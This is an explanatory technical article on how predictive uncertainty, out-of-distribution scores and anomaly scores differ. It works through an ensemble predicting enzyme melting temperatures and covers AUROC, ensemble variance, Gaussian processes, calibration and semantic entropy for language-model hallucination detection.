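# Predictive uncertainty, out-of-distribution scores and anomaly scores: three different signals about a model's output

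## Three questions to ask about a model's output

A machine-learning model learns from examples how to turn an input into an output, such as a photograph into the name of an animal or a protein sequence into a temperature. After training, it returns an output for any input in the right format, and a wrong output usually looks like a right one. Engineers therefore compute warning scores to decide which outputs to trust and which to check. Three kinds are common. Predictive uncertainty is the spread of the outputs that are possible under the model for a given input. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score ranks inputs by how likely they are to come from a different source than the training data. An anomaly score ranks cases by how far they depart from a dataset treated as normal.

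Each of these three signals helps answer a different question. Predictive uncertainty is about how far the output could vary, an out-of-distribution score is about whether the input came from a different distribution from the training data, and an anomaly score is about whether the case departs from what we call normal. A strange input can raise all three at once, which is one reason people confuse them.

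### An ensemble that predicts melting temperatures

An example from protein engineering helps to distinguish the questions. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and heat disables them by unfolding them. *Role of simple descriptors and applicability domain* (McGuinness, Pan and colleagues, 2018) defines an enzyme's melting temperature as the temperature at which half of its molecules are still folded. Industry wants enzymes that survive heat, but measuring melting temperatures is slow, so researchers try to predict them from the protein's amino acid sequence. Much of their data comes from the Meltome Atlas, a collection of measurements on about 48,000 proteins from 13 species. *Seq2Topt* describes one such predictor, which uses only the sequence as input. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight, fell to 7.57 °C in training.

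An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task, and its output is usually the average of the models' outputs. In *TemBERTure*, Rodella, Lazaridi and Lemmin (2024) trained each version of their melting-temperature network three times, changing only the random seed, then searched the resulting 18 models for good combinations. This section uses a simpler ensemble of five networks. Each returns a temperature for the sequence and an estimate of how much laboratory measurements of such an enzyme would vary.

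### What each question compares

How far could the output for a given enzyme vary? Predictive uncertainty measures this as the spread of values that the ensemble allows for that enzyme. The spread is narrow if the five networks predict 61, 62, 62, 62 and 63 °C and little scatter in laboratory measurements. It is wide if their predictions range from 48 to 70 °C (epistemic uncertainty), or if they agree on 62 °C but predict that measurements will scatter by 7 degrees (aleatoric uncertainty). The spread is a property of the model, so another ensemble would give a different spread even if it were trained on the same data.

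The out-of-distribution (OOD) question is whether an input sequence came from somewhere other than the training distribution, which is the probability distribution that produced the training data. The answer does not depend on the temperature the ensemble predicts. Nobody can write down the training distribution for melting temperatures. It depends on which species the laboratories grew, which proteins their instruments detected and which results the researchers discarded. For example, the data for *DeepSTABp*, another predictor, include a melting temperature only if the melting curve fitted the measurements well and repeat experiments varied by less than 2 degrees. Replacing the ensemble with a different model trained on the same data does not change the true answer, though new training data can. Many OOD scores do change with the model, because they are computed from its internal values.

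To judge whether a case is normal, somebody must choose a reference set to compare it with, such as every natural enzyme in a public database or last year's production batches in one factory. The case can be an input, a measurement, an output or a combination of them. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point whose density (probability per unit of input space) under the distribution of normal behaviour is at or below some threshold. What counts as normal can also depend on context. In the paper's example, a mean daily temperature below freezing is an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica. Any normal case can become an anomaly if the reference set is replaced, but replacing the ensemble can change the anomaly score only if the case includes the ensemble's output.

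### Four enzymes

Any one of the scores can be high while the others are low. In this table, the temperatures are invented and each score works as its designer intended. The reference set is a large database of natural enzymes, much broader than the training data.

| Enzyme | Ensemble's output | Predictive uncertainty | OOD score | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar family, noisy measurements | 62 ± 7 °C | high | low | low |
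| Family absent from the training data | 54 ± 2 °C | low | high | low |
| Rare natural variant, present in the training data | 71 ± 2 °C | low | low | high |
| Familiar and typical, but the output is wrong | 63 ± 2 °C (measured: 51 °C) | low | low | low |

The enzyme with noisy measurements has many relatives in the training data, and its sequence is ordinary. But repeat measurements on its family differ by several degrees, and the networks have learned to predict that noise. An ensemble without noise estimates could miss it. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to the company's software for physical simulation with neural networks, explains that the spread between members measures only their disagreement. Given enough data, five networks can predict nearly the same average for a very noisy quantity.

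The five networks return almost the same temperature for the unseen family, although none was trained on such an enzyme. As the NVIDIA guide also points out, an ensemble's spread doesn't measure distance from the training inputs, so it can stay narrow far from them. Networks that share their data and design can easily extend the same pattern to unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently label a picture of an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has a feature that separates the two. The enzyme's anomaly score stays low because its family is common in the database. The networks' lack of training on this family is a reason to doubt their prediction of 54 °C, but the prediction may still be correct because some patterns carry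 over.

The rare variant, by contrast, differs from nearly everything in the database, but the training data contain it along with its measured temperature, and the networks have learned that temperature well. Ruff and colleagues make a similar distinction, in which a LaPerm, a rare cat breed, is an unlikely draw from the cat distribution, whereas a dog comes from a different distribution. An OOD score that relies on density might wrongly flag the variant as coming from another distribution.

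The enzyme in the last row has plenty of close, well-measured relatives and looks like any other member of its family, yet the output is 12 degrees off. Research on real predictors makes such a case plausible. *Supervised Learning of Protein Melting Temperature* (García López, Salomon and Boomsma, 2025) examined why published models seemed so good at ranking proteins by melting temperature. Much of the success came from differences between species, which show in the overall mix of amino acids. Within a species, the ranking was far worse. The paper's baseline model, trained on all species together, had an average error of 6.17 °C, while giving every protein the average of its species had an error of 5.16 °C. If a single change in the sequence destabilises an enzyme, five networks that have all learned the general mix of amino acids will all miss the change, and their predictions will agree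 on the wrong temperature.

### Error is a fourth thing

Error is the gap between an output and the truth, so computing it requires a measurement. The scores are available before that measurement and are used to predict where errors are likely. How well they predict errors varies by task and has to be tested.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) separates two problems, detecting whether a classifier will get an example wrong and detecting whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. It tests one score, softmax confidence, on both. A classifier computes a raw number z for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Softmax confidence is the highest of these probabilities. With two classes and raw numbers of 2 and 0,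 it is 0.88. This score can be very misleading if read as the probability that the output is correct. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score was still useful for ranking outputs, because correct outputs tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

The link between uncertainty and error can be much weaker for proteins. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* (Greenman, Amini and Yang, 2025) tested seven uncertainty methods, including ensembles, on three protein datasets. In the tests where the new proteins differed most from the training proteins, the correlation between uncertainty rankings and actual error rankings was near zero for most methods. None of these tests covered melting temperature, for which the benchmark included only a random split of the data.

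### What counts as another distribution

Inputs can change in two ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right labels still apply, as with a cartoon of a cat. Under semantic shift, inputs come from classes the model has no label for, such as the airplane in the cat-and-dog example. The unseen family is a covariate shift for the melting-temperature ensemble, because the enzymes in that family do have melting temperatures. A protein that never folds has no melting temperature, so any number the ensemble returns for it is meaningless. This is about as close to semantic shift as a task without classes can get.

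Researchers disagree about how much of this an OOD score should catch. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that most work looks for semantic shift only. Detecting covariate shift is controversial because people expect a good model to work despite it. The survey makes an exception for high-risk tasks such as medical imaging, where a developer may want the model to decline anything unlike its training data. By that reasoning, the usefulness of an alarm on the unseen enzyme family depends on how far users want the ensemble to generalise.

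The three names come from separate traditions. Anomaly detection goes back to statistics, where formal definitions of "discordant observations" date from the 19th century, according to Ruff and colleagues. Predictive uncertainty owes much to Bayesian modelling, which replaces the single best setting of a model's parameters with a probability distribution over settings, and so produces a range of outputs. Work on OOD detection in deep learning is much more recent. Yang and colleagues date the term to 2017, though Hendrycks and Gimpel used it in October 2016. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and Hendrycks, 2021) observes that researchers pursued OOD detection and anomaly detection independently, although the two share ideas.

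Usage still varies between authors. Ruff and colleagues treat "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" as synonyms because the detection methods are essentially the same. Yang and colleagues classify anomaly detection as a branch of OOD detection, which they define broadly. RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's research institute, lists statistical outliers among the situations that produce OOD inputs, but says they are not technically OOD.

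Current work also blurs the distinction between uncertainty and OOD scores. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) presents OOD detection as thresholding an uncertainty score. *Predictor-Guided Latent Space Codon Optimization for Maximizing Protein Expression* (2026), which designs genes that yield more protein, equates disagreement among an ensemble of ten networks with distance from the training data. Disagreement and distance often go together, but equating them misses the case of the unseen enzyme family. Li and colleagues reject outright the use of uncertainty as an OOD score, because uncertainty about which label is right is a different quantity from uncertainty about where an input came from. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) adds a practical difference. The OOD task changes with the foreign examples that testers pick, unlike selective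 prediction, where a model answers some inputs and declines to answer the rest.

### How to test a score

An engineer needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. She flags inputs that score above it and accepts those that score below it. Two measures of how well a score separates inputs are common in the literature, and a small example illustrates both.

Suppose an engineer tries an OOD score on 20 enzymes from the training distribution and 4 from outside it. The first 20 score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. The other 4 score 10.5, 16.5, 25 and 30.

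AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case (here a foreign enzyme) scores higher than a random negative one (a familiar enzyme). Pairing each of the 4 foreign enzymes with each of the 20 familiar ones gives 80 pairs. The foreign enzyme at 10.5 outscores 10 familiar ones, the one at 16.5 outscores 16, and the other two outscore all 20. The foreign enzyme therefore scores higher in 66 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.825. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

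FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the in-distribution inputs. To accept 19 of the 20 familiar enzymes, the engineer accepts every score up to 19. That threshold also accepts the foreign enzymes at 10.5 and 16.5, two of the four, so FPR@95 is 50%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and an accepted foreign enzyme is a false positive because the convention counts in-distribution inputs as positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) spell out this convention in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. AUROC is the same if OOD inputs are counted as positive instead, as long as one also reverses the sign of the score.

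A respectable AUROC can thus go with a poor FPR@95. An AUROC of 0.825 is "good" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offer and call debatable, yet half of the foreign enzymes got through. Real tests show the same gap. In one comparison by Liang and colleagues, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.953 and still let through 34.7% of the foreign images. Their own method raised the AUROC only to 0.991, but let through just 4.3%.

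AUROC can also measure how well a score detects wrong outputs rather than out-of-distribution inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.97 for softmax confidence on handwritten digits and 0.87 on a harder set of images with 100 classes.

Neither measure reflects how common foreign inputs are, which strongly affects the share of alarms that are false. If 100 of 10,000 incoming enzymes are foreign, the threshold from the example flags 50 of them and 495 familiar ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is correct.

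## Predictive uncertainty: how far the output could vary

A single trained network predicts one temperature for each enzyme, which doesn't show how far the prediction could vary. To measure predictive uncertainty, engineers need several predictions for the same enzyme that are consistent with the training data, and an estimate of how much the measurements scatter. In Bayesian modelling, the predictions come from the posterior, which is the probability distribution over the network's parameter settings given the training data. Combining the predictions from all settings, weighted by the probability of each setting, with the measurement scatter gives a distribution over temperatures. The width of this distribution is the predictive uncertainty.

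For all but the simplest networks, nobody can compute this average exactly. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout approximate it with a few networks, and Gaussian processes replace the network with a model that has an exact formula. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* warns that approximations that take little compute often differ substantially from the reference posteriors that researchers obtain by slow, careful sampling.

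### The variance of an ensemble

The five networks of the melting-temperature ensemble train on the same data from different random starting points. Let μ be the temperature that a network returns for a sequence and s² its noise estimate, written as a variance. During training, a measured temperature y adds this penalty:

½ log s² + (y − μ)² / (2s²)

If a network predicts little noise where its errors are large, the second term, the squared error divided by s², increases the penalty. Predicting a lot of noise everywhere doesn't help either, because log s² grows. On average, the penalty is lowest when s² equals the mean squared error around μ, so the network learns its noise estimate from the size of its errors, whatever their cause.

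The five pairs of numbers then have to become one variance. Suppose we pick one of the networks at random and draw a temperature from its distribution. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. For a single network, the average of the squares is s² + μ². Across the five networks it is therefore mean(s²) + mean(μ²), and subtracting the square of the overall average μ̄ gives

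total variance = mean(s²) + [mean(μ²) − μ̄²].

The bracket is the variance of the five means. The total variance is the mean of the members' noise variances plus the variance of their means, which measures how much the members disagree. This result is called the law of total variance. The noise term is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement term as epistemic uncertainty. An example with two invented enzymes shows how different the terms can be.

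| | Enzyme A | Enzyme B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' means | 60, 61, 60, 59, 60 °C | 48, 55, 61, 68, 73 °C |
| Noise standard deviation, every member | 4 °C | 2 °C |
| Ensemble's output | 60 °C | 61 °C |
| Mean noise variance | 16 | 4 |
| Variance of the means | 0.4 | 79.6 |
| Total variance | 16.4 | 83.6 |
| Total standard deviation | 4.0 °C | 9.1 °C |

For enzyme B, the means differ from 61 by −13, −6, 0, 7 and 12. The squares of these differences add up to 398, so their mean is 79.6.

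More training data of the same kind would barely reduce the uncertainty for enzyme A. Even if all five networks predicted the same mean, the variance would only fall from 16.4 to 16. For enzyme B, measuring some of its relatives could remove most of the uncertainty. An engineer who looked only at disagreement would give enzyme A a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, which is far too small for an error bar. The disagreement term is also a rough estimate. With five networks whose means follow a normal distribution, its standard error is about 70% of its value.

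### Dropout and Gaussian processes

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's internal units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same enzyme through the network many times, and take the mean and variance of the predicted temperatures. NVIDIA recommends 20 to 30 passes. This method requires only one trained network, compared with five for an ensemble, but every prediction takes extra passes. Unless the network also has a noise output, the variance measures only epistemic uncertainty.

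That variance depends heavily on the dropout rate. In a final layer that adds up contributions from its units, dropout switches off each unit with probability p and scales up the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average unchanged. A unit that contributes c degrees then adds c² · p/(1 − p) to the variance. If c is 3, that comes to 1 at a dropout rate of 10% and 9 at a rate of 50%, with the same weights and data. NVIDIA's software therefore offers a version called concrete dropout, which learns the rate during training. According to NVIDIA's guide, if the engineer forgets to turn dropout back on for prediction, all passes return the same output and the variance is exactly zero, but no error message appears.

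A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions from inputs to outputs. The engineer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together before any data arrive. A common choice, the radial basis function kernel, depends only on the distance between the inputs: k(x, x′) = exp(−distance²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale. Nearby enzymes then have similar temperatures, and distant ones are unrelated. Butler, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*, give the standard formulas for a new input x:

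mean = **k**(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **y**

variance = k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **k**(x) + σ²

Here **y** holds the measured temperatures, K the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and **k**(x) the kernel values between the new input and each training input; I is the identity matrix and σ² is the noise variance. The formula starts with k(x, x), the variance before any data, and subtracts a term for the information the training data provide about that input. This term is never negative, so the data never increase the variance.

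The measured temperatures affect the predicted mean, but once the kernel and the noise level are fixed, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie. An enzyme whose close relatives have very different temperatures gets the same variance as one whose relatives agree. Engineers usually fit the kernel and the noise level to the measurements, so the temperatures do influence the variance, but only through settings shared by the whole dataset. NVIDIA's Gaussian process layer adds a small network that predicts the noise separately for each input.

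### Uncertainty about classes

In some tasks, the model predicts a class instead of a number, such as whether an enzyme survives an hour at 60 °C. The standard measure of uncertainty for these predictions is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

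Entropy splits in much the same way as variance. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' entropies, and the epistemic part is the remainder, which is the mutual information between the output and the choice of model.

Suppose two networks both predict a 50% chance that the enzyme survives. Their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's own prediction, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one network instead predicts 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50% and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is zero, so the whole bit is epistemic. A user who sees only the average can't tell these two cases apart. Most cases lie in between. If the networks predict 90% and 50%, the total is 0.88 bits, of which 0.73 are aleatoric and 0.15 epistemic.

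Variance also works for classification. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) treats each class as a yes-or-no outcome, so the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over the members and the epistemic part is the variance of p. In the example, both pairs of networks have a total variance of 0.25, which is entirely aleatoric for one pair and entirely epistemic for the other.

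### Away from the training data

Whether predictive uncertainty rises as inputs become less familiar depends on the assumptions built into the model. A very simple model shows this well because every step can be calculated exactly.

Let the model be a straight line through the origin, y = wx + noise. The slope w has a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance is 1. The training data are 100 inputs, half near −2 and half near +2, so their squares add up to about 400. For this model, the variance of the slope after training is 1/(1 + 400), and the predictive variance at an input x is

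1 + x²/401.

That gives a variance of 1.01 at x = 2, where half the data lie, and 1.25 at x = 10, far outside the data. The variance is lowest at x = 0, where it is 1.00, although the nearest training inputs are 2 units away. Every line in this model passes through the origin, so the model has no uncertainty about the line's value there. If the true relationship is a curve that misses the origin, the model's prediction at 0 will be wrong, and its predictive variance there will still include only the noise.

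A Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel behaves differently on the same inputs. The figures below assume that the prior variance, noise variance and length scale are all 1.

| Input | Distance to nearest data | Variance, line | Variance, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 98 | 25.9 | 2.00 |

The Gaussian process has high predictive variance in the gap between the two clusters and on the far side of them. The variance levels off at 2, the prior variance plus the noise, so it is about the same for inputs that are somewhat far away and extremely far away. The kernel causes this levelling off. The line is also a Gaussian process, with the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, and Butler and colleagues note that linear and periodic kernels can give more surprising patterns. In one of their tests, a Gaussian process forecast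 household electricity use in a Portuguese city with a kernel that combined a repeating cycle with distance in time. The forecasts were usable for a few days, then drifted back to the prior, and the variance became too large to be informative.

Classifiers can even become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region the raw output for each class changes linearly. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, the gap between the two largest raw outputs usually grows in proportion to the distance, and softmax turns the growing gap into near-certainty. If the gap is half the distance, a two-class network has a confidence of 0.88 at a distance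 of 4 and 0.99995 at a distance of 20. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* includes in its timeline a 2020 remedy by Kristiadi and colleagues that treats only the network's last layer in a Bayesian way.

Networks that predict temperatures also become linear far from the data. If the members of an ensemble have different slopes there, their predictions will eventually diverge, but the enzymes people want to test may never lie that far out. The variance from a dropout layer depends on how large the units' contributions are, not directly on distance from the data, so an unfamiliar enzyme that activates the units weakly gets a narrow spread.

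Engineers can try to combine the strengths of Gaussian processes and neural networks by putting a Gaussian process on top of a network, so that it measures distances between the network's internal features. This works only if the features preserve the relevant distances. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, describe how a network can map inputs from unrelated regions onto the features of training inputs, so that no final layer can distinguish the two. They tested spectral normalisation, a constraint on the network's weights that helps preserve distances, on artificial problems with known uncertainty. For four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, it raised the correlation between the estimates and the true values by 0.10 to 0.11, but it made no difference to ensembles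 or dropout.

Even a good measure of distance misses some unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines, then selected red wines that were no further from the training data than the white test wines but still had unusual combinations of properties. Disagreement within the ensembles increased on these red wines, but variance hardly changed for the two Gaussian process methods that had done best on the artificial problems.

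### Whether the two parts really come apart

Splitting uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts is useful if they call for different actions. High epistemic uncertainty about an enzyme family is a reason to measure more of its members, whereas high aleatoric uncertainty may be a reason to use a more precise instrument. If the two estimates always rise and fall together, they can't help researchers choose between these actions.

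*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this by reimplementing 19 uncertainty methods and comparing them on 13 tasks, using photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and small pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over class probabilities, whose uncertainty the entropy formula can split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. For each of these methods, the paper ranked the images by aleatoric and by epistemic uncertainty and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

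Some of this correlation is real, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones. Models have less experience with them, so both kinds of uncertainty should be higher. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. When they paired the entropy of an ordinary classifier with a score based on distance from the training data, the correlation was only 0.15. This is good evidence that the formulas are at fault, at least for the image classifiers they tested.

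Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty also requires an accurate estimate of each. On ImageNet, one benchmark used disagreement between people who had labelled the same image as a stand-in for true aleatoric uncertainty. For almost all methods, the aleatoric estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with this disagreement. The benchmark is limited, as its authors acknowledge, to two classification datasets and to models trained on plenty of data, where little epistemic uncertainty may remain.

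Wizgall and colleagues reached a milder conclusion for numerical outputs. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the targets themselves, drawing functions and noise from known distributions. This let them calculate how uncertain an ideal learner should be. Across 312 such tasks, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true posterior variance had a rank correlation of 0.42. An ensemble of neural networks gave estimates of the two with a correlation of 0.36, so the estimates were no more correlated than the true values. Other methods did much worse. In one based on decision trees, the correlation was 1.00, which makes the second estimate redundant.

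The difference from the image benchmark is probably due partly to the type of output. A classifier computes both parts of its uncertainty from the same class probabilities, whereas a network that predicts temperatures can have a separate output for noise. Training can also make the parts less correlated. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports a substantially lower correlation on five benchmarks when one part of a model is trained on prediction errors and another on persistent disagreement about labels. But low correlation doesn't guarantee accuracy. In tests by Wizgall and colleagues, methods with little entanglement were not necessarily closest to the truth, and correlations with the true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69.

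They also showed that an ensemble's spread leaves out the model's own bias. If an ideal learner knows only the training data, the squared error it should expect from a given model is the sum of three terms: the noise variance, the spread of the functions that remain plausible, and the squared gap between the model's output and the average of those functions. Ensemble disagreement is meant to estimate the spread, but it does not reveal the gap, which is the bias. When all five networks make the same mistake, as they did for the enzyme that the ensemble put at 63 °C and the laboratory at 51 °C, the error can be almost entirely bias. All 17 methods in the tests tracked the spread of plausible functions better than they tracked the version of epistemic uncertainty that includes bias.

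A deeper objection, which better estimates can't answer, is that the split depends on the model. Two enzymes might have the same mix of amino acids in a different order, with one unfolding at 55 °C and the other at 65 °C. A model given only the mix can do no better than predict 60 °C for both. If such pairs are typical, an error variance of 25 will remain however many enzymes it trains on, and the model will learn to output that value as its noise estimate. A model also given the order could predict both temperatures, so this error is irreducible only for the first model.

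*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) makes this argument with a straight line fitted to curved data. Some researchers count the leftover error as aleatoric because more data won't remove it, while others count it as epistemic because a better model would. NVIDIA gives a practical case from airflow simulations, where the same shape always produces the same result. With no noise to estimate, the trained noise output instead reflects where the model is structurally wrong.

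The definition of epistemic uncertainty is also open to dispute. If it means disagreement, it is at its maximum for the two networks above that are certain of opposite classes. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that under a rival definition, which counts how many models remain plausible, it is close to zero because only two are left. For some inputs, the aleatoric part has no clear meaning. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) gives the example of a pigeon shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The classifier returns probabilities, but the training distribution provides almost no basis for deciding what they should be.

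Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) report in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* that the average entropy of the members is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value, even where that value is well defined. The split is best used as a guide to what to try next. Strong disagreement about enzyme B is a good reason to measure its relatives. A large noise term for enzyme A suggests that more of the same data won't help, but a different model still might.

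### Calibration

An error bar should reflect the total variance, however one labels its parts, and it should be the right size. A model that predicts ranges is calibrated if, for example, about 95% of its 95% ranges contain the measured temperature. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence are correct. Testers often summarise a classifier's miscalibration as expected calibration error. They group outputs by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct outputs in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

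Calibration can't be checked on a single enzyme, because its temperature either falls inside the range or doesn't. Calibration describes a population of cases, and it can differ greatly between groups within that population. Suppose a tester tries the ensemble on 900 bacterial enzymes and 100 animal ones. The 95% ranges contain the measured value for 873 of the bacterial enzymes and 77 of the animal ones. The total is 950 out of 1,000, so the ranges are perfectly calibrated overall, even though they fail for almost a quarter of the animal enzymes. If a laboratory then uses the same ensemble on equal numbers of both, the ranges will contain the measured value only 87% of the time, because animal enzymes make up a larger share of the cases.

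Real shifts can have mild or severe effects. In the tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, calibration on ImageNet held up when they slightly corrupted the images, for instance by blurring them, and two methods became better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the same degree of corruption significantly worsened the calibration of an ordinary classifier and one type of ensemble. The researchers suggest that the huge variety of ImageNet photographs may explain the difference. A small, specialised set of melting temperatures lacks that variety, so good calibration on familiar proteins is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

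If a model is miscalibrated, engineers can often correct it with data they held back from training. Temperature scaling divides the raw number a classifier gives each class by a constant, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on those data. With two classes and raw numbers of 2 and 0, dividing by 2 lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73. The same constant applies to every input, so the correction does little to separate right outputs from wrong ones. On ImageNet, temperature scaling greatly reduced calibration error but separated right outputs from wrong ones no better than the uncorrected classifier did. Across all the methods that Mucsányi and colleagues compared on ImageNet, performance at calibration and performance at separating right outputs from wrong ones had a correlation of only 0.09.

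A melting-temperature model could be calibrated without showing which predictions to doubt. If it gave every enzyme the dataset's average temperature and a range wide enough to cover 95% of the enzymes, its ranges would be right 95% of the time but would be identical for every prediction. Similarly, multiplying all of a miscalibrated ensemble's standard deviations by one number can improve its calibration without changing which predictions have the largest standard deviations. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a more flexible method for classifiers that adjusts the aleatoric and epistemic parts of an ensemble's uncertainty separately, so that inputs with different mixtures of the two receive different corrections.

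### Semantic entropy for language models

A language model can state the same fact in many ways, so the entropy of its wording can be high even when the meaning stays the same. Semantic entropy measures variation in meaning instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both arbitrary and incorrect. Confabulations are only some of the hallucinations, or false statements, that language models produce.

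*HalluScan* (2026) describes a method in which the tester asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks words. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, compares the answers in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other. The method treats each group's share of the answers as its probability, and the score is the entropy of those probabilities.

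Suppose a model is asked ten times which bacterium Taq polymerase, an enzyme used to copy DNA, comes from. Six answers name *Thermus aquaticus* in various wordings, three name *Thermus thermophilus* and one names *Escherichia coli*. These shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a semantic entropy of 1.30 bits. The entropy would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning and 3.32 bits if they all had different meanings. Two answers count as equivalent only if each follows from the other. "A heat-loving bacterium" follows from "*Thermus aquaticus*", but not the other way round, so the vague answer isn't equivalent to the precise one.

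Long answers contain many claims, so they need a variant of the uncertainty measure. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes one that scores a single claim against 25 new answers to the same prompt. Each answer is classified as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score is the entropy of the proportions of answers in these three categories.

Semantic entropy can be measured without retraining the model or accessing its internal values. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that Farquhar and colleagues found it consistently better at detecting errors than measures based on the probabilities of individual words, on both short questions and long texts. Letting the model decline to answer when semantic entropy was high also improved its overall accuracy.

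Later tests show that the performance of semantic entropy depends heavily on the kind of error. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied it to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. With five answers per question, semantic entropy separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, not far above guessing. Classifiers that read the model's internal values reached 0.77 to 0.92. TruthfulQA is an unusually hard test for a measure of variation because a model that has learned a misconception tends to repeat it. Sampling only five answers also makes rare alternatives unlikely to appear.

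The problem also shows up on ordinary questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for each reading-comprehension question it used from the SQuAD dataset. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. Their semantic entropy is zero, as it is for a correct answer that the model always repeats, so any threshold that caught these errors would also flag every consistent correct answer. The paper trains the model to vary its answers more, in the hope that uncertain answers will then differ in meaning as well as in wording.

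*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that a Mistral model had more hallucinations with high certainty when the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was 0.5 instead of 1. A threshold chosen at one temperature may therefore not suit another.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) explains the blind spot by classing semantic entropy as purely aleatoric, which means it doesn't capture gaps in the model's knowledge. All the answers come from one model, so the entropy split has no disagreement between models to measure. The explanation goes a little too far, because a language model that lacks a fact will often spread its answers over several guesses, which raises semantic entropy. If the model has instead firmly learned one wrong answer, asking again produces the same answer. An ensemble of language models could expose the error if some members had learned something different. If they had all learned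 the error from the same text, their answers would agree as closely as the five networks did on the enzyme at 63 °C.

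## Density: how probable the input is under the training data

An ensemble's predictive uncertainty can stay low for an enzyme family that is absent from the training data. Engineers can look for unfamiliar enzymes more directly by modeling the inputs and ignoring the melting temperatures. A generative model learns a density p(x) from the training inputs, and engineers use −log p(x) as an OOD score, so low-density inputs get high scores. The idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. The predictor has had few training examples where the density is low, so its output there is less trustworthy.

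Integrating the density p(x) over a region gives the probability that an input falls there. The density itself is not a probability and can exceed 1. Researchers often call p(x) the likelihood of the input.

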